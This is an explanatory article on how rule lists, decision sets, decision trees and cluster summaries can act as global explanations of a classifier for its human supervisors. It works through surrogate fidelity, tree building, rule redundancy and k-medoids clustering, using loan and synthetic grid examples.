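# Rules, decision trees and clusters as explanations for people who supervise classifiers

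## What a supervisor of a classifier does, and what the summaries show

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and many, including neural networks, are too complicated to read directly. The supervisor is the person responsible for what the classifier does. They check its answers, supply corrections and decide how far to trust it, usually with the help of a simplified account of how it behaves.

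A local explanation accounts for a single answer, for example that salary counted most towards approving this application. A global explanation summarises the classifier's behaviour over all inputs, for example that it approves nearly everyone over 24 who earns more than 50,000. Global explanations can be if-then rules, a decision tree, or clusters of similar cases, each with a description. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) includes decision rules, decision trees and typical examples among twelve forms of explanation that people can follow without technical training.

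Whether rules, decision trees or clusters serve a supervisor best is still an open question. In *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) tried cluster summaries on artificial data with a simulated supervisor, and left rules, trees and real data to later work. In their follow-up, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020), they used rules and real data sets, but the supervisor was still simulated.

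A global explanation of a complicated classifier is usually a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier and shown in its place. For example, a tree of five questions might imitate a neural network. The surrogate's fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the classifier. If the tree and the network agree on 940 of 1,000 applications, fidelity is 94%. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the classifier is right. A supervisor looking for the classifier's mistakes needs a surrogate that reproduces them.

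### Four tasks

Supervision comes down to four tasks, and it pays to keep them apart.

One of a supervisor's tasks is to predict what the classifier will do. For example, a loan officer may want to know how the classifier will treat an application before submitting it. Researchers test this with forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and guesses the classifier's answer. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) distinguish this from counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes one attribute of the input to flip the answer.

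To find where the classifier is wrong, the supervisor also has to compare its behaviour with the world. A supervisor who knows that the classifier refuses every loan applicant under 25 can predict those refusals correctly, but needs knowledge of lending to recognise that some of them are mistakes.

The supervisor next corrects the classifier, perhaps by labeling a new example or editing a rule. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2022) separate understanding from control because a person can see a flaw and have no good way to act on it.

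Last, the supervisor decides whether to rely on the classifier, in general or for the case at hand. Popordanoska and colleagues make this a separate requirement, alongside learning from few examples. They add that persuasive information that misrepresents the classifier's quality violates this requirement.

Recent work on evaluating explanations makes similar distinctions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) separates the aims of simulating a model, detecting its errors, relying on it appropriately and making more accurate decisions. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) treats trust, understanding, usefulness and performance as related outcomes that cannot be substituted for one another.

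*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act contains a similar list. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article does not apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed its start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

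### One classifier in four formats

Teso and colleagues illustrate rule explanations with a loan classifier that approves applicants older than 24 who earn more than 50,000, and consultants older than 45. Suppose it refuses everyone else.

As a rule list, which a person reads from the top until a rule applies, the classifier could look like this:

1. If age is 24 or less, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if salary is above 50,000, approve.
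3. Otherwise, if the job is consultant and age is above 45, approve.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The list is short because each rule applies only to people whom the rules above it don't cover, so a rule can mislead when read alone. Rule 2 on its own is false, because the classifier refuses a 22-year-old who earns 60,000. The last line, the default, covers a large and mixed group of people without describing any of them.

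A decision set has no order, so every rule must hold by itself:

- If salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24, approve.
- If the job is consultant and age is above 45, approve.
- If age is 24 or less, refuse.
- If salary is 50,000 or less and age is 45 or less, refuse.
- If salary is 50,000 or less and the job is not consultant, refuse.

The supervisor can now check each line without reading the others, and the refusals have stated reasons. However, the decision set is longer, and its rules can overlap. A consultant of 50 who earns 60,000 satisfies both approval rules, which does no harm here. In a decision set fitted to a real classifier, overlapping rules may give different answers, and the reader then needs a further convention for choosing between them.

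As a decision tree, the same classifier is a branching sequence of questions:

- Is salary above 50,000?
  - Yes: is age above 24? If yes, approve; if no, refuse.
  - No: is age above 45?
    - Yes: is the job consultant? If yes, approve; if no, refuse.
    - No: refuse.

Each applicant follows a single path of at most three questions. But some simple facts don't appear on any single branch of the tree. For example, the classifier approves every consultant over 45, but a reader has to combine two branches to confirm this, because the first question splits off the better-paid consultants.

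A cluster summary divides the applicants into groups and shows each group with a typical case (the prototype), a class and a description. For an imagined pool of applicants it might be:

| Typical case | Class | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant, aged 30, earns 53,000 | Approve | Salary above 50,000, age above 24 |
| Shop manager, aged 41, earns 38,000 | Refuse | Salary 50,000 or less, age above 24 |
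| Trainee, aged 22, earns 24,000 | Refuse | Age 24 or less |

The cluster summary is the only one of the four that describes recognisable people, and a loan officer may find it easier to judge a shop manager who earns 38,000 than an inequality. It is also the only one that is wrong about the classifier. The classifier approves a 50-year-old consultant who earns 40,000, and the list, the set and the tree all reproduce that decision. The cluster summary puts this applicant in the middle row, where most people are refused, so it doesn't show the exception. More clusters could bring it back, but they would make the summary longer.

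All four leave out whether the classifier's answers are correct and, unless the designer adds the counts, how many applicants each rule or branch covers. The supervisor has to supply the missing knowledge. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* gives an example from a hepatitis data set, in which a rule predicts death for patients between 38.5 and 48.5 years old whose alkaline phosphate is above 73. Popordanoska and colleagues expect a doctor to accept or reject such a rule with little effort. That is plausible, but they did not test it with doctors.

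### When a summary helps with one task and not another

A format that makes a classifier easy to predict does not necessarily make its mistakes easy to find. The best experimental evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and model predictions. The presentations differed only in whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants saw its formula or a black box.

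In the first experiment, people who saw the formula of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although following them would have helped. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference did not recur in the second experiment.

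Participants then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the formula contained everything they needed to spot it. The formula seems to have drawn their attention away from the odd apartment. Two later experiments support that reading. When participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, those with the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than before. When participants saw an on-screen note that an apartment was unusual, the gap between those with the formula and those with a black box nearly disappeared.

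The model in these experiments was a linear formula for prices, so the results cannot be used to rank rules, trees and clusters. But the warning about measurement still applies. How well people predict a model's output is weak evidence of how well they find its mistakes, and people who predict better can even find fewer mistakes.

People can also make better predictions than a model they only partly understand. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, deliberately trained a poor model of hourly bicycle rentals and showed 42 people plots of how each feature affected its predictions. Participants' own forecasts had an average error of about 99 rentals, against the model's 121. Yet they correctly answered only about 48% of questions on how the model worked (20% would be expected from guessing) and 33% of questions on where it went wrong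 (17% from guessing). They may have used common sense about weather and bicycles to compensate for the model's errors. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot separate the effect of common sense from that of the plots.

Such gaps are to be expected because each job requires different information. To predict an answer, a supervisor needs only the part of the summary that applies to the case. To find a mistake, the supervisor must notice that something is missing or odd, often in a region the summary presents as unremarkable. Correcting the classifier requires something specific to work with, such as a counter-example or a clause to edit, and relying on it requires some idea of how often it fails and on which cases. The loan tree above is excellent for prediction but contains nothing about failure rates. Even for prediction, no format should be expected to work best everywhere.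 Bin Rawshan and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of rules with weighted factors and found that neither is always better, because results change with the task and the data.

### The running example

One artificial data set helps illustrate all four tasks. Popordanoska and colleagues built it for a training method in which the supervisor, rather than the machine, picks the training examples. It has 1,041 points on a plane. The 100 red points form 25 small groups of about four, arranged in a five-by-five grid, and the 941 blue points are scattered evenly over the space outside the groups.

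Suppose a classifier labels 6 of the 25 red groups red and everything else blue. Each group has four points, so it labels 24 red points correctly and the other 76 incorrectly.

| | Classifier answers red | Classifier answers blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red points (100) | 24 | 76 |
| Blue points (941) | 0 | 941 |

Its accuracy is 965 out of 1,041, or 92.7%, which looks respectable until one notices that a program answering "blue" to everything would reach 90.4%. When one class is rare, other measures are more informative. Precision is the share of the classifier's "red" answers that are correct, here 24 out of 24, or 100%. Recall is the share of the truly red points that it finds, here 24 out of 100, or 24%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

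F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1.00 × 0.24 / 1.24 ≈ 0.39

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so perfect precision cannot hide poor recall.

The 76 missed points are unknown unknowns, which are mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence and so cannot flag. A red point in the far corner of the grid, in an area that the classifier confidently labels blue, is one of them. Unknown unknowns are a particular problem for active learning, in which the machine selects the cases that a person labels. It usually selects the cases it is least certain about, such as a point on the edge of a red group it has already found. In the experiment by Popordanoska and colleagues, this strategy kept selecting points at the edges of known groups and found only a fraction of the other groups.

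A person who could see the whole plane would do better, and a global explanation is meant to give that view in compressed form. But an explanation can have high fidelity and still leave out the useful part. For example, a surrogate with the single rule "always blue" agrees with the classifier on 1,017 of the 1,041 points, a fidelity of 97.7%, yet it hides even the six red groups that the classifier has found. A surrogate that showed those six groups and left the rest of the grid blue would raise fidelity by only 2.3 percentage points, but it would let a supervisor who knows that red points occur all over the grid see 19 gaps.

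## Building a rule list or decision tree that summarises a classifier

To build a surrogate, a designer trains a simple model on the classifier's answers instead of the correct ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of inputs, either from existing cases or by generating new ones.
2. Run the classifier on each input and record its answer.
3. Fit a tree, rule list or decision set that predicts the recorded answers.
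4. Limit its size, so that a person can read it.
5. Measure its fidelity on fresh inputs that played no part in the fitting.

Building a surrogate tree takes a few lines of code with standard software. In one example, *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, trains a neural network, records the classes it predicts for the training data and fits a tree of depth three to those classes. Such a tree has at most eight leaves (end points), and a reader answers at most three questions to reach one. Because the tree is fitted to the predicted classes rather than the correct labels, a faithful surrogate copies the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

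### What the fitting minimises

In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska and colleagues write the problem as a trade-off between faithfulness and simplicity. The designer looks for the surrogate g that makes this sum as small as possible:

(average over inputs x of M(h(x), g(x))) + λ × Ω(g)

Here h is the classifier, and M is the penalty when h and the surrogate g give different answers. In the simplest version, M is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of inputs on which they disagree. Strictly, the average is over all the inputs the classifier will ever receive, weighted by how often it receives each one. Nobody can compute that, so the designer averages over a sample. Ω(g) is the surrogate's complexity, for example its number of rules. The positive number λ sets how much extra disagreement the designer will accept for a surrogate with one fewer rule.

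The running example shows how much the best surrogate depends on λ. The classifier answers "red" on 24 of the 1,041 points, in six groups of four. A rule that describes one of these groups removes four disagreements, which lowers the average disagreement by 4/1,041, or about 0.0038. If λ is 0.001, this reduction is larger than the penalty for adding a rule, so the best surrogate includes all six rules. If λ is 0.005, the penalty is larger, and the best surrogate is the single line "everything is blue".

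The sample matters as much as λ. According to Popordanoska and colleagues, designers commonly draw inputs close to the real data, so that the surrogate imitates the classifier on most cases. But rare answers then carry little weight. If the designer instead draws half the sample from points that the classifier labels red, each red group makes up a twelfth of the sample, and its rule is worth including at any λ below 0.083.

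### Growing the tree

Most tree-learning programs, including the standard algorithm CART, are greedy, meaning that they choose one question at a time and never revise it. CART starts with a single leaf that gives the classifier's most common answer. It then tries every question of the form "is this feature at most t?" and keeps the one that best separates the answers.

Tree-building algorithms usually score a question by how much it reduces Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares. Suppose the classifier approves 50 of 100 loan applicants and refuses the other 50, so the impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. The question "is age 24 or less?" splits off 25 applicants, all refused, and that group has impurity 0. The remaining 75 applicants comprise 50 approvals and 25 refusals, with impurity 0.44. Weighted by group size, the impurity after the split is 0.33, so the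 question reduces impurity by 0.17. The algorithm repeats this for each new leaf until the tree reaches its size limit or no question reduces impurity further.

Each split leaves fewer cases for the next one, so the questions deep in the tree may be chosen from only a handful. The designer of a surrogate tree can avoid this by inventing new inputs and having the classifier label them. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs. For each leaf, they then drew new inputs that met all the conditions leading to it, 1,000 at a time in their test on diabetes risk, and ran the classifier on them. Their trees had higher fidelity than CART's on every data set they tried. The gain was largest on a prostate cancer data set with only 97 patients, where fidelity to a random forest (a classifier that combines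 many trees), measured as an F1 score, rose from 0.82 to 0.90.

More samples also made the trees more stable. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes classifier and compared them in pairs. With 20,000 samples per split, an average of 67% of the corresponding nodes were identical, compared with 25% for an older method. About a third of the questions still changed from one run to the next, so a supervisor shouldn't read much into the exact question at a particular node.

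Designers can also search for the best tree, list or set of a given size instead of growing one greedily. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that existing programs for finding optimal rule models would also work for surrogates if the classifier's answers replaced the true labels. It also describes a method that Vidal and Schiffer published in 2020 for turning any random forest into a single tree that gives identical answers on every input. A surrogate for a random forest can therefore have perfect fidelity, but even the smallest identical tree may be too large to read. Checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

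Surrogates meant for people to read are much smaller. In experiments on real data, Popordanoska and colleagues fitted a decision tree and extracted between 5 and 30 rules from it, depending on the data set. Fidelity, again measured as an F1 score, was usually above 80%. They report that this worked better than more advanced rule learners based on many trees.

### Measuring fidelity

When the classifier gives one answer rarely, overall fidelity hides failures, as the 97.7% fidelity of "everything is blue" has already shown. The remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each of the classifier's answers. The F1 score does something similar if the classifier's answers take the place of the truth. Three surrogates for the running example compare as follows:

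| Surrogate | Overall fidelity | Agreement where the classifier answers red | Agreement where it answers blue | F1 for red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is blue | 97.7% | 0 of 24 | 1,017 of 1,017 | 0 |
| Three red rules, otherwise blue | 98.8% | 12 of 24 | 1,017 of 1,017 | 0.67 |
| Six red rules, otherwise blue | 100% | 24 of 24 | 1,017 of 1,017 | 1 |

Fidelity can also be measured for each rule. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) reports each rule's fidelity on the cases it covers, along with its coverage. This is more useful to a supervisor than one figure for the whole summary, because a rule that matches the classifier on 99% of its cases deserves more trust than one that matches it on 70%.

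A summary can match a classifier closely even when the classifier is poor. The diabetes forest that Bastani and colleagues summarised had an F1 score of only 0.24 against the patients' real outcomes, so even a perfect summary of it would describe a weak model. A close match can also miss the part of a model's behaviour that makes it better than a simpler one. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but predicted the real values worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

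A surrogate can also give the same answers as the classifier but reach them differently. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement on answers, from internal fidelity, which is similarity in how the two models reach them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice in which a classifier predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the classifier well with a rule that mentions only race. The rule would predict many answers correctly, but a supervisor who tried to remove race from the classifier would find that the classifier doesn't use it. One partial check is to rank the features by importance in both models and compare the rankings.

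### From a tree to rules

Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule. The conditions are the answers along the path, joined by "and", and the conclusion is the class at the leaf. The hepatitis rule that Popordanoska and colleagues print comes from a path of this kind:

If age ≤ 48.5 and age > 38.5 and alkaline phosphate > 73.0, then die.

The rule mentions age twice because the path contains two questions about age, which together limit it to a ten-year range. If a path contained both "age ≤ 60" and "age ≤ 48.5", the designer could drop "age ≤ 60". The rule describes the classifier's prediction and may be based on few patients, since the whole data set has 155. Showing the number of patients next to each rule would let the doctor see how much evidence supports it.

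For the running example, a rule for one red group needs four conditions, one for each side of a box around the group. With invented coordinates, a faithful rule list begins like this:

1. If x > 0.9 and x ≤ 1.1 and y > 2.9 and y ≤ 3.1, red.
2. Otherwise, if x > 1.9 and x ≤ 2.1 and y > 0.9 and y ≤ 1.1, red.

Four more rules of the same form follow, and then the default, "otherwise blue". The list has perfect fidelity, but its six rules use 24 conditions to describe 24 points, and the default covers the other 1,017. The classifier is right about every point in the six boxes, so all 76 of its mistakes fall under the default. A supervisor who checks the list rule by rule will approve six correct rules and then reach a default that is wrong on 7.5% of its points, without showing which ones.

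A tree has no default, so it has to divide up the blue area too. Enclosing one red group takes four questions and produces five leaves, one red and four blue. The blue leaves give the supervisor bounded regions to question, and the designer can attach counts and typical cases to them. But they make the tree longer, and because their boundaries follow the red groups that the classifier has found, the boundaries may not be near the 19 groups it has missed.

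### What a rule means in a list, a set and a tree

A rule in a list applies only where no earlier rule applies, so rules further down the list have more hidden conditions. Fully explaining why a point in the running example is blue would require naming a condition it fails in each of the six red rules.

The corresponding weakness of a decision set is that its rules can conflict. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) call this negative overlap in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*. In one of their examples, which uses deliberately arbitrary features, a rule gives class 1 to blue items with a positive salary, an age above 10, a weight above 80 and any size except 140. Another rule gives class 0 to anything with a size above 120 and a weight below 85. A blue item with a positive salary, an age of 30, a weight of 82 and a size of 130 satisfies both, so the reader can't predict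 its class from either rule alone.

Trees avoid such conflicts, because every input follows exactly one path. Their typical fault is redundancy, which means conditions that a rule doesn't need. Siala and colleagues prove that a redundant condition is always one of two kinds:

- A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the rest of its own rule, given what is known about the world. If only people of 18 or over have a salary, a rule that requires a salary gains nothing by also requiring an age above 10.
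- A condition is globally redundant if other rules with the same answer already cover every case that it excludes. Suppose that b or w is true of every input, and that two rules give the same answer, one for "a and b" and the other for "a and w". The b is unnecessary, because any input with a but without b has w, and the other rule covers it.

The loan tree from the previous section contains global redundancy. Read as rules, its five paths are:

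- If salary is above 50,000 and age is above 24, approve.
- If salary is above 50,000 and age is 24 or less, refuse.
- If salary is 50,000 or less, age is above 45 and the job is consultant, approve.
- If salary is 50,000 or less, age is above 45 and the job is not consultant, refuse.
- If salary is 50,000 or less and age is 45 or less, refuse.

The salary condition for consultants over 45 is unnecessary, since the classifier also approves the better-paid ones. The salary condition in the rule that refuses people aged 24 or under is also unnecessary, as is the age condition in the rule about non-consultants. Deleting these three conditions turns the tree's paths into the decision set of the previous section. The rules become shorter and more general, but they now overlap.

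Siala and colleagues then tested how often these faults occur in models from four widely used programs, which they ran on public data sets with a one-hour limit per model:

| Program and type of model | Models (timed out) | Average number of rules | Overlap among pairs of rules with different answers | Models with a globally redundant condition | Share of conditions redundant in those models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
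| scikit-learn, greedy classification trees | 196 (21) | 35 | None possible | 175 | 33% |
| Interpretable AI, optimal classification trees | 177 (0) | 17 | None possible | 135 | 10% |
| Orange, decision sets | 127 (12) | 175 | 50% | 13 | Near 0% |
| Boomer, boosted rules | 180 (16) | 97 | 99% | 20 | Near 0% |

Every greedy classification tree that finished within the limit had at least one globally redundant condition, and on average a third of the conditions were unnecessary. Optimal trees were shorter and had less redundancy. The decision sets had almost no redundancy but a great deal of conflict. Boomer's 99% comes from its design, which combines the votes of many overlapping rules to gain accuracy. These programs learned from real labels rather than another classifier's answers, but a designer fitting a surrogate would use the same kinds of program and should expect the same faults.

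Conflicts and redundancy matter because people tend to read a rule as the reason for an answer. Siala and colleagues show when this is justified. If a rule conflicts with no other, its conditions are enough to guarantee the answer. If the set also has no redundancy, every condition in the rule is necessary for that guarantee. They left rule lists out of their study because earlier work had shown that finding a minimal reason for a list's answer is NP-hard. They also used a method called Anchors to generate local explanations as rules, and found conflicts between these rules for every classifier they tried. So a designer can't safely build a global explanation just by collecting local ones.

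Two teams, each testing its own method against someone else's, reached opposite conclusions about which form imitates a classifier best. Bastani and colleagues found that their trees had higher fidelity than rule lists and decision sets. However, the programs for lists and sets required them to cut continuous features into bins, which turned 4 inputs into 28 in one task and probably caused much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues report that their surrogate rules outperform surrogate trees in many respects. They argue that rules are more flexible because all paths in a tree must share its first question, whereas a designer can generate each rule independently.

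### Trees and lists that hand over difficult cases

A partially interpretable model classifies simple cases with a tree or rule list and passes the rest to a black box. The tree or rule list also determines which cases to pass on, so a supervisor can see where the explanation stops. Unlike a summary of a classifier, it produces the system's actual answers for the cases it keeps, so its fidelity on those cases is not in question.

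Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, choose which cases the tree passes to a black box by minimising the system's error rate plus λ times the share of cases passed on, where λ is the penalty for leaving a case unexplained. Suppose a leaf's majority answer is wrong for 12% of its cases and the black box is wrong for 5% of them. With λ at 0.05, passing them on gives a total of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, which is less than the 0.12 from keeping them, so the leaf passes them on. With λ at 0.10, the total for passing them on rises to 0.15, so the leaf keeps them.

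Explaining more cases can reduce accuracy. On a data set of 4,601 emails, the black box alone identified spam with 94.7% accuracy. When a tree handled 31% of the test emails and the black box handled the rest, accuracy was 93.6%. It fell to 90.9% when the tree handled 54%, and to 83.0% when the tree handled 80%.

Schwartz and colleagues compared their trees with rule lists that Frost and colleagues developed in 2024 for the same purpose. They used 13 data sets, each split randomly into training and test data 10 times, and matched coverage, so that the readable part of each system handled the same share of cases. On average, three versions of the tree did better than the lists by 0.61, 0.84 and 0.96 percentage points. These gaps come from the small data sets, where the results are noisy. On the four largest, with more than 10,000 cases each, no difference exceeded 0.4 points in either direction.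 Schwartz and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a difference, though one of the three averages is a little over twice its standard error, which is at most weak evidence for trees. Frost and colleagues found that lists did better, but they compared one setting of each method, at different levels of coverage.

The algorithm used to grow the tree also made little difference. Three algorithms, including an exhaustive search, had average scores within 0.6 points of each other over 15 data sets. Taking the black box's errors into account when growing the tree clearly helped only on artificial data, where the black box was always right on half of the inputs and predicted at random on the other half. Designers can therefore choose between a list and a tree for reasons other than accuracy, such as how well their supervisors can read each one.

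### Using a readable model in the first place

Rudin argues that designers should use a readable model for high-stakes decisions rather than fit a surrogate to an unreadable one. Her central claim is "Explanations must be wrong." A surrogate that matched the classifier everywhere could replace it. A surrogate with 90% fidelity gives a wrong account of a tenth of the cases, and Rudin concludes that one can then trust neither the explanation nor the classifier. The designer also has two models to debug.

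This argument is stronger if readable models are nearly as accurate as other models, and Rudin holds that they usually are for tables of meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It uses more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved predictions more than changing the algorithm could.

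Readable models are still improving. *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) presents a rule learner that can decline to answer when its evidence is weak. Its average accuracy over 30 data sets was 2.6% higher than the next best rule learner's. The comparison was with other rule learners, so it doesn't show how much less accurate the new one is than black-box models, if at all.

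One of two replies to Rudin is that choosing a readable model sometimes does reduce accuracy, while explaining a black box loses little. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures both effects with AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, and a readable model that adds up one curve per feature scored 0.900. A predictor built solely from explanations of the black box scored 0.895, so the explanations conveyed nearly as much about the task as the readable model. But these were explanations by feature, not rules or trees. Rudin's experience with the electrical grid also suggests that the 0.017 gap between the black box and the readable model, measured on a fixed data set, could shrink once people read the model and improve the data.

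The other argument is that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, compare surrogates with the idealised models of science, which are literally false but still help people understand and predict. They cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. The study is good evidence that approximate explanations can help, but its explanations were local and visual, so it is little evidence that a list of rules would.

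Rudin's 90% argument is also weaker when a supervisor can run both models, because software can compare their answers on each case and flag the 10% where the surrogate gets the classifier's answer wrong. This doesn't catch cases where the two models give the same answer for different reasons, as in the example of race and criminal history, so Rudin's objection still holds for those.

For tables of meaningful features, the sensible first step is to train a small tree or rule list on the real labels and compare its accuracy with the black box's. If it loses no accuracy that matters, a surrogate is unnecessary. The supervisor will still have to look for mistakes, because the apartment-price experiments showed that people can read a model and still miss them. But many supervisors don't get to choose the model. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping models like COMPAS secret, and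 sees policy as the only way round this. A supervisor whose supplier won't open or replace the model can still build a surrogate, which requires only the ability to run the classifier on chosen inputs.

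## Building a cluster summary

A surrogate tree or rule list divides the inputs where the classifier's answers change. A cluster summary divides them mainly by similarity, and then reports the classifier's usual answer in each group. Popordanoska and colleagues built theirs with k-medoids, a standard method in which k is the number of clusters. A medoid is the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to the other members. The method looks for the k medoids that make this sum as small as possible:

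sum over all cases x of d(x, m(x))

Here m(x) is the medoid nearest to x, and d is the distance between two cases. A simple version works as follows:

1. Pick k cases as starting medoids.
2. Assign every case to its nearest medoid.
3. In each cluster, find the member with the smallest total distance to the others and make it the new medoid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose six loan applicants are aged 21, 23, 25, 41, 45 and 52, k is 2, and the starting medoids are the applicants aged 21 and 23. Everyone except the 21-year-old joins the 23-year-old's cluster. The 41-year-old has the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster, 49 years, and becomes its medoid. The 23-year-old and the 25-year-old are now closer to the 21-year-old, so they switch. The medoids move to 23 and 45, nobody switches again, and the procedure stops with the applicants' distances to their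 medoids totaling 15 years. Other starting medoids can lead to a worse result, so designers usually run the procedure several times and keep the best result.

The better-known k-means method uses averages as centres, so it would put the centre of the older group at 46, an age that none of the six applicants has. A medoid is always a real case, so it can serve as the prototype the supervisor sees. The k-medoids method also needs only the distances between cases, so it can handle a feature such as job, which has no average.

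### Adding the classifier's answers

Popordanoska and colleagues treat each case's label as an extra feature when clustering, because clustering the inputs alone would ignore the classifier. They use the supervisor's label where there is one and the classifier's prediction otherwise. Their experiment began with five labelled examples, so at first nearly every label in the summary was a prediction. They then give each cluster its majority label, its medoid as a prototype, and a textual description, which they suggest taking from a decision tree or rule list.

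The designer has to decide how much the classifier's labels should affect the clusters. One way to control this is to add a fixed penalty w to the distance between two cases whenever their labels differ. If w is 0, the labels have no effect, and if w is very large, cases with different labels end up in different clusters.

In the running example, the classifier labels 24 of the 1,041 points red, and a summary with 10 clusters shows a red cluster only if w is fairly large. With ten medoids, the average point is about 0.6 from its medoid, where one unit is the spacing between neighbouring red groups. Giving the red points their own medoid leaves nine for the other 1,017, which lengthens their distances by about 5%, or some 30 units in total. The red points' distances also grow, because their six separate groups share one medoid. The saving is 24w, and by a rough estimate w must be about 2 or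 3 for this to outweigh both increases. Even then, the red cluster's prototype comes from one of the six groups, so the supervisor learns little from it about the other five.

When there are many features, adding one more column may hardly change the clusters. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) appended the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong it is on a case, to a long list of image features. Standard clustering often failed to find the groups where the classifier did badly, probably because the other features outweighed the loss. A label would have the same problem. If a data set has 100 features, each scaled to have a variance of 1, two random cases differ by about 200 in squared distance, and a label coded as 0 or 1 adds at most 1 to that.

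### Distance and features

The choice of distance measure can change which answer the summary shows for a case. With raw numbers, a difference of 1,000 in salary outweighs a difference of 40 years in age, so clusters of loan applicants would amount to salary bands. The designer can correct this by counting every ten years' difference in age, every 10,000 difference in salary and a different job as 1 each, and adding them up.

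The cluster summary in the first section was wrong about one applicant, a 50-year-old consultant who earns 40,000 and whom the classifier approves. On this scale, the applicant is 2.1 from the 41-year-old shop manager who earns 38,000, and 3.3 from the 30-year-old consultant who earns 53,000. The applicant therefore joins the shop manager's cluster, which is marked "refuse". If the designer counts a difference in job as 3, the distances become 4.1 and 3.3, and the applicant moves to the approved cluster. Adding the predicted label with a weight of 2 has the same effect. The summary now matches the classifier's decision for the applicant, although the classifier hasn't changed. But the approved cluster's description, "salary above 50,000, age above 24", doesn't fit the applicant's salary.

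For images and text, the features usually come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. The choice of embedding affects which weaknesses the clusters reveal. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained image classifiers with known weak groups and tried to recover those groups by clustering. They scored each attempt by how many of the ten most typical cases in a cluster belonged to the weak group. General-purpose image embeddings scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own internal features. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on a misleading clue, such as a chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. The internal features have to represent any clue the classifier uses, but they may not represent a distinction it overlooks.

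### The number of clusters

With 10 clusters, the running example averages about 104 points per cluster. If the 76 missed red points fall evenly across the clusters, each cluster contains seven or eight of them. The classifier labels them blue, so they add to the blue majority. Even a cluster with two or three of the red groups the classifier found contains only 8 to 12 points labeled red. Unless w is large, all ten clusters in the summary are therefore blue. The summary's fidelity is then 97.7%, the same as that of the one-line surrogate "everything is blue".

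The ten prototypes do add something. About 7% of all points are missed red points, so there is roughly an even chance that at least one of ten randomly chosen prototypes is one. A supervisor who knows the correct colour of that point will see the mistake. More clusters mean more prototypes and more such chances:

| Clusters | Average size | Missed red points per cluster | Prototypes that are missed red points |
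|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 104 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| 25 | 42 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 21 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 7 | 0.5 | 11 |

The last column is a rough guide, because medoids lie near the centres of their clusters and are not a random sample.

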